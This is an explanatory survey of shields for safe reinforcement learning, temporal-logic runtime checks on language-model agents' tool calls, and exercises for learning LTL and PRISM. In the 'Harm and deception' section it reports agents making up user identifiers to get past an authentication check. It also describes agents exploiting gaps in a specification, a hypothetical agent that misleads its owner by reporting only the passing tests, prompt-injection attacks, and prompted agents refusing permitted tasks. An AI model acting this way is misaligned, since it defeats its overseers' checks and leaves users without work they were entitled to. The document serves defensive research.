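A per-step threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a row. In each, action A is safe and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The requirement is that the total risk over four steps is at most 0.1. Each time the agent selects B, the shield calculates the risk as if the agent will take A from then on. The result is 0.1, so the shield allows B. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

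A shield could track how much risk the agent has already taken, but Heck and colleagues prove that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent gets one of two tasks with equal probability, and in each it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm. The probability of harm must not exceed 0.5. An agent that chooses the harmful action in only one of the tasks, whichever it is, meets this bound. A shield that never interferes with an agent that meets the bound must therefore allow the harmful action in both tasks. But then it also allows an agent that chooses the harmful action in both, which causes harm with probability 1. This happens because the shield has information only about the task that came up, while the agent's total risk also depends on what it would have done in the other.

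A shield that guarantees the bound must therefore exclude some safe agents. Heck and colleagues build one gradually from a log of an agent's choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add a choice from the log, together with the history that led to it, if every agent the enlarged shield permits would still meet the bound. The order matters because choices added early can leave too little of the permitted risk for later ones.

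In a power-management model with a bound of 0.01, an unshielded agent reached the bad state with probability 0.479. A shield whose relative threshold used differences instead of ratios allowed all of the agent's actions and left the risk unchanged. The shield built from the log kept the risk to 0.01 and allowed 79% of the actions. In a drone model with a bound of 0.2, the log-based shield allowed 66% of actions, compared with 21% for a shield that permits only the safest ones.

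### A budget for risk

A different design asks the agent to divide its risk in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. At each step, the agent chooses its action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget to every state that could come next. The shield requires two things:

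- The expected next budget is no more than the current one.
- Each state's budget covers at least the lowest risk achievable from it.

In the two-task example, the agent starts with 0.5. It can assign 1 to the first task and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This avoids the impossibility result because the agent commits before it knows which task it will get.

A budget can also permit actions that a threshold would block. With a budget of 0.05, the ask, act or wait agent can ask first, assign a budget of 0.1 to the case where the request fails, and act if it does. The request fails half the time, so the expected budget is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 would have blocked "act".

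Both designs depend on the model's probabilities being right. Suppose a designer tries "act" 20 times in a simulator and uses the observed frequency of harm to estimate its probability. If the true probability is 0.1, there is a 39% chance of seeing harm at most once. The estimate would then be 0.05 or lower, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use confidence intervals, as in an interval MDP, and require the bound to hold for the worst probabilities within them. After 20 trials without harm, a 95% interval for the probability of harm still extends to 0.17. Its upper end falls below 0.05 only after 72 such trials. With any number of samples, the designer can make the intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at once with 95% confidence, and the shield's guarantee then holds with the same confidence. More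 data makes the intervals narrower and the shield less restrictive.

They compared the two approaches on a streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With small and moderate samples, shields based on point estimates often failed to reach the required probability of safety. The robust shields met it wherever the team could build them, but agents using them earned less reward when data was limited, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were too small to build one. The proof is stronger evidence than the measurements, because each measured safety rate comes from three training runs with 15 test episodes each.

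The same idea extends to nested PCTL formulas. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a paper for the 2026 KR conference, enforce requirements such as

P≥0.9[G P≥0.6[G(not unsafe)]].

A specification can require that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 0.6. The 0.6 bound could mark the point at which a human should take over. The agent tracks a promised probability for each path formula, and the shield allows only choices that can meet all of these promises, even during training. The formulas come from the restricted part of PCTL described earlier, and the method needs exact transition probabilities. The method handled a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states.

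### When an assumption breaks

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, any behaviour outside the model counts as a permanent win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After a single event that the model rules out, every action leads to a winning state, so the shield allows all actions and raises no alarm.

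GR(1) is a part of LTL in which a formula lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees that the agent must provide in return. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) monitor these assumptions and repair the specification when one of them fails. GR(1) synthesis is fast enough to run during deployment.

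The main example is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that the two never happen together. When they do, a learning program first weakens the assumption. If no controller can then meet both guarantees, the program also weakens one of them, and a synthesis tool builds a new shield. In this example, the new rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

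In tests where the assumption failed, the adaptive shield met the repaired rules in every episode, while a fixed shield that had enforced both original rules never met the repaired ones. In Seaquest, where the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as expected, the adaptive shield always kept the submarine supplied and the fixed one never did. The agent's average reward still fell from 225 to 59 because it had trained under the old conditions.

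The success rate in the mine measures compliance with the weakened rules, so it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also had to judge which rule was less dangerous to weaken, and they considered pumping near methane worse than leaving the water high. If the human stopped answering the file agent, a repair could relax either the clean-up rule or the fresh-approval rule, and an owner would want to make that decision before the software does.

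### How mistakes reach the shield

A shield enforces its specification exactly, including any mistakes. These are some of the ways in which the file agent's shield could go wrong if the agent deletes files directly again:

| Source | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | (not del) W ok instead of the fresh-approval rule | After one approval, the shield allows every deletion |
| Formula | del → ok, with no G | The shield restricts only the first step |
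| Label | del is true only when a deletion succeeds | After a failed deletion, the agent can retry without a new approval |
| Model | "archive" never deletes, although it removes the original | The shield allows "archive" without approval |

The mistakes in the table are harder to notice than excessive strictness, which soon attracts attention because the shield blocks harmless actions. Each mistake makes the shield more lenient, so the agent finishes more tasks and the log shows fewer blocked actions. With the wrong formula or label, the log also shows no violations, because the software uses the same formula and label to count them. With the mistake in the model, the monitor does record an unapproved deletion as a violation. But the model rules out such a deletion, so once it happens, the game counts as won and the shield blocks nothing from then on.

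Training can make a gap in the specification more harmful. For example, an agent rewarded for freeing disk space has a reason to make any deletion that the shield wrongly permits.

The traces written to test the formula can also test the finished shield, if someone produces the events in the real system instead of setting the propositions by hand. After one approval and one deletion, the shield should block a second deletion. Repeating the test with a deletion that fails would expose the wrong label. To expose the wrong model, the tester would need to try every tool that can remove a file.

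## What can temporal rules say about language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts mainly by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order, issue a refund or delete a file. The software around the agent receives each call before running it and can log it. The log is a finite trace, so LTLf applies once someone has decided which facts about a call count as propositions.

### From tool calls to propositions

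Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a fixed vocabulary for this. These are some of its entries, filled in with examples:

| Proposition | True when |
|---|---|
| Call(refund) | the agent calls the refund tool |
| Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 | the refund is for at most $42 |
| OutHas(login, "ok") | the login tool's result contains "ok" |
| Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2 | the agent has made at most two transfers so far |

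Each position in the trace is one action by the agent, and a tool call and its result share a position, so X means "at the agent's next action". Ordinary code does any counting and supplies the result to the formula as a true-or-false proposition. For example, LTL can't by itself express the rule that deletions never outnumber approvals, but the rule becomes G p if code maintains a proposition p that is true whenever deletions so far don't exceed approvals so far.

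"Authenticate before reading data" becomes (not read) W auth, which has the same form as the first-approval rule. Temporal logic suits such rules because whether a call breaks them depends on earlier calls. Reading an order is normal after authentication, so a filter that checks one call at a time can't detect that an agent read an order without authenticating first.

Temporal rules for language-model agents are open to the same mistakes as older specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, expresses the rule that access requires authentication as G(not auth → not access). This is correct if auth means "the user is logged in". If auth means "authentication happens now", the formula forbids access even one step after authentication.

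One of the example rules that Xiao and colleagues print has a similar problem. In English, an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula amounts to

(not send) W confirm,

which never mentions reading. It accepts a run in which the agent gets a confirmation, reads an untrusted web page and then sends an email. G(read → ((not send) W confirm)) would reject that run.

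### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can also refer to the data in a call. Its main construct, Before(A, c, B, d), requires that whenever the agent calls tool A and condition c holds, it has already called tool B in a way that meets condition d. Four other constructs cover calls that must come later, sequences that must occur, conditions on every call to a tool, and calls that must happen at least once, but there is no "next" operator.

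In a shop, for example, the agent may fetch an order only after identifying the customer who owns it. Agent-C translates such a rule into first-order logic, which can quantify over times and values:

for every time t and order o, if the agent fetches o at t, then at some earlier time s it looked up a customer, and the result was the owner of o.

One rule covers every order, whereas plain LTL would need separate propositions for each. Agent-C finds the owner by calling read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. The same technique would let the file agent's rule require approval for the particular file, but one approval would still cover repeated deletions of that file.

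Checking happens during generation:

1. The language model writes a tool name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C checks the argument types and looks up any data that the rules need.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks Z3, an automatic solver, whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules.
4. If none could, it deletes the text back to the start of the tool name and makes the model try again, with a penalty on repeating the rejected call.
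5. After a set number of failures it records an error message, which the model sees in its next prompt.

Step 4 requires access to the model's token probabilities, so with commercial models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B. The agent followed every rule with both, but its success rate on retail tasks was 37% with prompting again and 42% with step 4. Prompting again also used about two thirds more output tokens.

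Some rules require something to happen later, such as closing every opened file. These rules never block a call in step 3, because the agent could still comply. Agent-C checks them when the agent tries to finish. If a file is still open, the session ends in an error state, so it isn't covered by the proof of compliance, which applies only to sessions that end normally.

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer with a request. A task counted as a success only if the agent also followed the rules.

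| Model and domain | Kept the rules without Agent-C | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of tasks. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. In the retail ones, Agent-C reduced the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing from 29% to zero. Tasks with Qwen3-32B took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no safeguard.

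### What the 100% measures

The 100% score measures conformance to the rules, which the researchers wrote from the benchmark's policy documents. A system that refuses every call that breaks a rule will score 100% even if the rules don't match the policy.

The printed rules don't always match the policies they formalize. For example, the retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the printed rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing "gift_card". The rule doesn't check that the card exists or whose it is, though the refund tool may.

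Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a worse rule in a side experiment, and Kamath and colleagues call it correct. Part of the rule joins six "before" conditions with "or". Each condition is vacuously true if the agent never calls that condition's first tool, so this part restricts nothing until a session has used all six of those tools. The machine-written rules also scored 100%. "Harm" in these tests means only carrying out a sequence of calls that the researchers had listed as malicious for that task.

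### Contracts for agents

Xiao and colleagues use LTLf in their ContrAgent system, which grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. The assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If a limit is invalid, the log shows whether the service or the agent was at fault.

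ContrAgent turns each half of the contract into an automaton, much like the locked/unlocked monitor. It can use the automata to block a call before it runs or to check a finished log. After a refund, a guarantee such as G(refund → F confirmation) stays pending until the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries to stop before then, ContrAgent sends it a reminder, and the contract fails if the agent stops anyway.

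The main test was SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents an explicit procedure and a mix of permitted and forbidden requests. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
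| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompting worked less well as procedures gained constraints. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks because it refused too often. On a weaker model, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

SOPBench makes specifications unusually easy to write because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of constraints that a program can compile, but the contracts still lacked some rules. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the contracts caught only 75%. Correcting the most influential proposition by hand raised this to 75.4%, so misread logs explained very few of the misses. The researchers attribute the gap to behaviour that no contract covered. The contracts caught 55% of the unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard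 to reconcile with the 98% in the live test.

Breaking a rule isn't always harmful, either. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but never without breaking a rule at least once. This was mostly due to one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude succeeded in all four attempts with no violations on 19–59% of tasks.

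### Repairing coordination between agents

Several agents working together can fail even if each behaves sensibly. Two agents that each hold a file the other needs will wait forever, a failure called deadlock. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures before the agents start. A language model writes a protocol that lists the agents, the messages they may exchange and the locks on shared resources. A program translates the protocol into TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic, and the model checker TLC searches every order in which the agents could act, within limits on the length of message queues. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol.

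All 48 test protocols eventually passed, 30 of them at the first attempt. None needed more than four repairs, and each check took under a minute. In one task, seven agents were writing a survey paper together. TLC found a counterexample in which a coordinating agent finished while another was still revising, which left three more agents stuck. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

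Running the agents is less reliable. In a paired comparison, checked protocols reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some runs still got stuck because TLC checked the protocol, not the agents. Each agent gets its part of the protocol as a prompt, and a monitor rejects messages and locks that the protocol doesn't declare, but nothing forces an agent to take the steps in order. Xia and colleagues also check only safety properties, such as the absence of deadlock. A protocol can pass even if some agent never gets its turn or the finished paper makes no sense.

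### Which logics do researchers use, and who writes the rules?

In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 13 of the 38 studies use temporal logic, more than any other formal basis. Four use theorem proving, and another four use methods based on graphs or automata. Nine rely on heuristics, such as a language model acting as judge. Only one study, ProbGuard, is probabilistic, and none checks PCTL formulas against an agent's plans as PRISM would.

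These counts are rough. Five of the 13 temporal-logic studies only translate English into formulas, and when three of the survey's authors rescreened part of the literature, they judged three of those five to be outside its scope. They also found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed, including AgentGuard, which does use probabilistic model checking. The shortage of probabilistic work is still striking, since a language model can act differently each time it gets the same prompt. Dantas and colleagues suggest requirements such as a probability below 0.01 of reading data without authentication. In PCTL that is

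P<0.01[(not auth) U (read and not auth)].

The survey argues that far more fields want agents than have experts in formal methods, but it doesn't count who writes the rules. Of the three systems above, one used rules written by researchers, one used rules that a language model wrote and people inspected, and one used rules that a language model wrote with only a checker. Dantas and colleagues point out that authorship is also a question of power, because rules derived from a company's policy may protect the company at its customers' expense. They add that rules derived from regulation may lag behind the technology, and they recommend public libraries of rules with named authors and version histories.

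### Harm and deception

Getting the order of events right doesn't help if the propositions are wrong. τ-bench's retail policy lets customers identify themselves with an email address, or with a name and postcode. "Authenticated" is therefore true of anyone who knows either set of details about a customer.

Agents can exploit this kind of gap. In an experiment by Dantas and colleagues, also on τ-bench, a safeguard blocked up to 94% of forbidden calls, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. A major reason was that agents made up user identifiers to get past the authentication step. No one has replicated the result, which comes from two small open models. Agent-C raised success rates on the same benchmark, perhaps because it makes the model look for a permitted call and can check identifiers against the database.

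"Deceives the user" is much harder to turn into a proposition. Suppose a coding agent emails its owner that all tests passed, but the log shows that the last test failed. A program can catch this by comparing the email with the log. But the agent could instead mention only the tests that passed. Every sentence would then be true, and whether the email is deceptive would depend on what the owner is likely to conclude from it, which the log doesn't record. "Harm" is similarly hard to define, because the same call to a payment tool can settle a bill or fund a fraud.

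ContrAgent's failures illustrate this limit. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages, ContrAgent cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others got it to write the attacker's text in its reply. Xiao and colleagues conclude that harms in free text need a separate check of the content.

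That check could be another language model, whose verdict serves as a proposition. The formula G(not deceptive) would then mean exactly that the judge model never returns the verdict "deceptive", so it would detect actual deception only as reliably as the judge does.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for specifications of this kind, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), combines three parts: a mathematical world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof can establish a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. The file agent's MDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker are a small example of these three parts.

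The obvious objection is that nobody can write the specification for a system that does open-ended work. Checking G(not harm) requires a world model that specifies in which states harm is true. This is feasible when the harm is deleting files, but for an assistant that gives medical, legal and personal advice to millions of people, it would require something close to a complete theory of what is good for them. A capable system can also exploit any harm the specification omits, as with the file agent's shield.

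The framework does not require a full account of human values. A specification only has to mark some effects as unacceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications that vary widely in ambition. A system with one narrow job can have a short specification, and a cautious specification can forbid some harmless actions to be sure of excluding the harmful ones. This approach works well for a power grid controller but less well for a general assistant, whose usefulness comes from doing things that nobody listed in advance.

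Later work has made more progress on the world model than on the specification. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) derives upper bounds on the probability that an action violates a safety specification when it is uncertain which world model is right. It does this by looking for cautious hypotheses that are still plausible given the data. A guardrail could then reject any action whose bound is too high. The method assumes the specification is given, so someone still has to define harm.

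Agent-C and ContrAgent avoid most of the problem by giving up generality. They need almost no world model because their rules concern calls that the software can detect and block. Even here, Dantas and colleagues warn of a "completeness illusion", in which people who hear that an agent has passed formal verification tend to expect it to be safe in general, although the proof covers only the written rules.

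## How does one learn to write specifications?

Writing a specification combines several skills that people can practise separately. The order below starts with judging single traces, because people make the fewest mistakes there and because a writer who can't judge a trace can't test a formula.

### What to read and which tools to try

The standard textbook is still *Principles of Model Checking* by Baier and Katoen, a 975-page book whose only edition came out in 2008. It suits readers comfortable with sets, graphs and proofs, and it includes exercises. Chapter 5 covers LTL, chapter 6 CTL and chapter 10 probabilistic systems. Beginners can go from chapter 3, on safety and liveness, straight to chapter 5. They can save chapter 4, on automata, until they want to know how monitors and shields work.

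Programmers may prefer to start with Forge, a modelling language designed for teaching (Nelson, Greenman et al., *Forge*, 2024). The first of its three levels uses only functions, the second adds relations, and the third adds LTL's operators, which chapter 5 of the Forge textbook explains. A good exercise is to describe a small system, look at the traces Forge produces and ask whether each one should be possible.

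Spot, which several studies in earlier sections used to compare formulas, is also a good learning tool. Its online translator draws the automaton for any LTL formula, so a learner can see that U and W produce different automata. Duret-Lutz (2026), in *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot*, recommends it for teaching how formulas relate to automata. Learners need to know the operators before they use it.

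For probabilistic specifications, the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues requires only basic probability theory. Sections 3 to 6 cover MDPs, reachability, rewards and PCTL. Readers can leave Sections 8 and 9, on multiple objectives and on checking a system part by part, for later. PRISM files for the examples are available online, so readers can work out each number themselves and then check it in PRISM.

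PRISM has its own tutorial, which begins with a Markov chain that simulates a die by tossing coins. The robot navigation part introduces MDPs, and the drone part introduces uncertain probabilities. PRISM's *Lectures*, a 20-lecture course that follows chapter 10 of Baier and Katoen, covers the theory. The slides date from 2011, but Igor Melatti still used them in a master's course in L'Aquila in 2025/26.

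People who know Python and MDPs can then work through the notebooks by Volk and colleagues, which use Storm to analyse the children's board game mentioned earlier. One exercise extracts the policy with the best chance of winning and tests it on a different goal, collecting all the cherries in time. The policy does this with probability 0.77, although another policy achieves 0.91. A second exercise lets each die probability vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best chance of winning, which is 0.63 with fair dice, becomes 0.43 with the least favourable dice and 0.80 with the most favourable.

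The lecture by Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, is a short introduction to shields. Its grammar for safety formulas includes X and G but not W, which learners need to add to express the file agent's first-approval rule. The conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is longer and explains both reinforcement learning and LTL from the beginning. Its notebooks use the open-source library MASA-Safe-RL to train agents behind a shield, with a small Pacman game as the main example.

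The *Handbook of Model Checking* (Clarke, Henzinger and colleagues, 2018) is better for looking things up than for learning the basics. It has 32 chapters by specialists.

The four tools are free, and these are the current versions:

| Tool | Version | Released | Easiest way to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4.11 | 9 October 2026 | Download for any major operating system |
| Storm | 1.14.0 | August 2026 | `pip install stormpy` |
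| Spot | 2.16 | 3 September 2026 | Online translator |
| Forge | 5 | – | Online textbook |

### How the LTL Tutor works

The LTL Tutor by Prasad and colleagues is a free website for people who know basic logic and have had a lecture or two on LTL. Learners choose the formula that matches an English sentence, or decide which traces satisfy a formula.

Each question starts from a random formula with at most four propositions, such as G(e → F h), which means that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later. To generate wrong answers for the tutor, a conventional mutation program would change symbols at random and might produce G(e and F h). Few learners would choose that formula, because the English sentence doesn't contain "and", and if someone did, their choice wouldn't reveal the reason for the mistake.

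Semantic mutation changes the formula only in ways that correspond to mistakes in the misconception catalogue:

| Wrong answer | Mistake |
|---|---|
| e → F h | Missing G |
| G(e → h) | Missing F |
| F(e → h) | F used in place of G |

For trace questions, the tutor generates traces from the correct formula and from its mutants, so a wrong trace also points to a particular mistake.

After a wrong answer, the learner sees an example that shows why the answer is wrong and how the chosen formula relates to the correct one. For trace questions, a stepper shows which parts of the formula hold at each position in the trace.

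The tutor also keeps a score for each misconception. Every wrong answer adds to the matching score, and recent mistakes count more than old ones. The scores influence the next random formulas, so someone who often forgets G will see more formulas that contain it. Once a learner has made five mistakes, the tutor adds a short text that describes the most likely misconception, explains what the operator does and gives an example. Prasad and colleagues chose the number five to avoid mistaking early slips for misconceptions, but they call it arbitrary.

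Two of the published mutation rules produce formulas equivalent to the original instead of wrong answers. One is for people who treat U as W, and it turns a U b into (a U b) and F b, but a U b already requires b to happen. The other turns (not a) U a into F a. If the tutor removes equivalent formulas, these rules contribute nothing, and if it doesn't, it can mark a correct answer wrong. Confusing U with W was the most common mistake when people read formulas or judged traces, so learners should practise that distinction separately.

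The tutor's English translations of formulas can also be confusing. The tutor has good templates for common patterns but translates other formulas piece by piece. For example, F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which someone could misunderstand without having any misconception about LTL. Prasad and colleagues decided against using a language model for the translations because it might introduce errors.

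### Exercises in LTL

The first exercise is to decide whether the trace {r} {r, g} { } { } … satisfies each formula in this table, with the last two columns covered.

| Formula | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| r U g | true | g holds at position 1, and r holds before that |
| r U (g and not r) | false | r still holds at the only position where g does |
| g W r | true | r holds immediately, so g doesn't have to |
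| (G r) U g | false | r doesn't hold forever from position 0 |
| G(r → F g) | true | g holds at or after both positions where r does |
| G(r → X g) | false | r holds at position 1, but g doesn't hold at position 2 |

The tutor supplies more questions of this kind. A reasonable test is to judge 20 new traces with at most one mistake, which someone guessing would manage about once in 50,000 attempts. The test should include some traces in which an awaited event never happens.

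Next, the learner can write formulas and check them with Spot. This command tests whether two formulas are equivalent:

`ltlfilt -f 'F r' --equivalent-to '!r U r'`

It prints the first formula if the two are equivalent, as they are here, and prints nothing otherwise. A learner can practice by picking ten English requirements from the pattern catalogue, writing a formula for each without looking at the answer, and then comparing. To pass, the learner needs nine correct formulas and, for any wrong one, a trace that satisfies either it or the correct formula but not both. This standard is demanding, since the researchers in the 2022 study got only 72% of their formulas right.

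The third exercise is to find a vacuous pass in the PRISM model of the file agent from an earlier section. Suppose the owner wants the agent to delete in the next step if an approval arrives while an error is outstanding:

`P>=1 [ G ((ok & err) => (X del)) ]`

PRISM reports that the rule is true. It holds because the agent's [wait] command sets err to false in the same step in which an approval can arrive, so ok and err are never true together. The learner should confirm this by checking that `Pmax=? [ F (ok & err) ]` returns 0 and that the rule still passes when `false` replaces `X del`.

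Removing `& (err'=false)` from the agent's [wait] command repairs the model. The query then returns 1, the version with `false` fails, and the original rule passes because the agent does what it requires.

### Exercises with probabilities and shields

PRISM's *Robot navigation* provides a model small enough to solve by hand. A robot starts in square 0 of a grid with six squares:

| Square | Possible moves |
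|---|---|
| 0 | East: to 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise stays. South: to 3 with probability 0.5, to 4 with 0.4, to 1 with 0.1 |
| 1 (hazard) | East: to 2. South: to 2 or 4 with probability 0.5 each |
| 2 and 3 (goal2) | None |
| 4 | East: to 5. West: to 3 with probability 0.6, otherwise stays |
| 5 (goal1) | North: to 2 with probability 0.9, otherwise stays. West: to 4 |

The task is to find the lowest and highest probability of ever reaching goal2. For the minimum, work backwards:

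1. From square 4, the robot can avoid goal2 forever by moving back and forth between 4 and 5, so the minimum is 0.
2. From square 1, going east leads to goal2 with certainty, while going south gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The minimum is 0.5.
3. From square 0, going south gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the robot keeps going east, it eventually reaches square 1, which gives 0.5.

Pmin is 0.5. Pmax is 1 because the robot can go south from square 0, then keep going west from square 4 or go east from square 1.

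PRISM's tutorial also asks for the highest probability of reaching goal2 within k steps without entering the hazard. The answers are:

- k = 1: 0.5, by going south.
- k = 2: 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, by going south and then, from square 4, west.
- k = 3: 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, by going south and then, from square 4, east and north.

The learner passes by working out all five numbers before opening PRISM, confirming them in PRISM, and explaining why the best move from square 4 changes. With two steps left, moving east and then north succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.84 for trying west twice.

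The final exercise is to build a shield, and Alechina and Logan's lecture has a three-state game to start with. States 0 and 1 are safe and state 2 is not. In state 1, the environment can force the game into state 2 whatever the agent does. In state 0, the agent can stay there. The winning region is therefore state 0 alone, and the shield allows only "stay".

The learner can then try to keep the robot out of the hazard. Both moves from square 0 can lead there, so no shield can eliminate the risk. Suppose the shield allows a risk of up to 0.2. Going south has a risk of 0.1. Going east has a risk of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, even if the robot goes south at the next opportunity, so the shield blocks that move.

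The reader can test the shield by deleting the command for going east from square 0 and running PRISM again. The highest probability of entering the hazard should fall from 1 to 0.1. The extra safety should also lower the highest probability of reaching goal1, from 0.5 to 0.45.

### Does teaching reduce errors?

There is little evidence that any of this teaching works. *Little Tricky Logic* warns that explaining LTL correctly may not be enough, because some misconceptions come from the everyday meanings of words and others from faulty mental models that students form while being taught. Much of the research on correcting misconceptions was done in physics, where students start with years of daily experience of the subject, so its methods may not work as well for LTL.

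The most direct evidence comes from the US class that answered questions before and after its lecture. The students made somewhat fewer errors afterwards, but the two surveys used different questions, and there was no control group. The small experiment on active learning with STL found no significant benefit.

The 2025 paper on the LTL Tutor reports how people used it, but not whether they improved. Many learners probably saw little of its adaptive teaching, since its roughly 254 users made 530 mistakes, about two each. The texts about misconceptions appear only after five mistakes, so at most 106 people could have seen one.

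In their March 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues examined whether learners give more correct answers as they answer more questions, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. This is a better test, but it still can't isolate the tutor's effect. Students on a course also learn from their lectures, which could make the tutor look more effective than it is. The tutor also gives people more questions on their weak points, which could hide their progress.

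*Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners with Varying Prior Knowledge* (2026) tested a tutor for logic proofs. Students who corrected faulty examples or worked through guided ones did significantly better on a final test than students who only read worked examples. Faulty examples helped students with more prior knowledge, and guided ones helped those with less. This is a reason to start beginners on step-by-step exercises and leave tasks like finding a vacuous pass until later, although writing a proof is a different skill from writing a specification.

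A convincing experiment would randomly assign learners to the tutor or to ordinary exercises, then ask both groups to write formulas several weeks later. No one seems to have done this yet.
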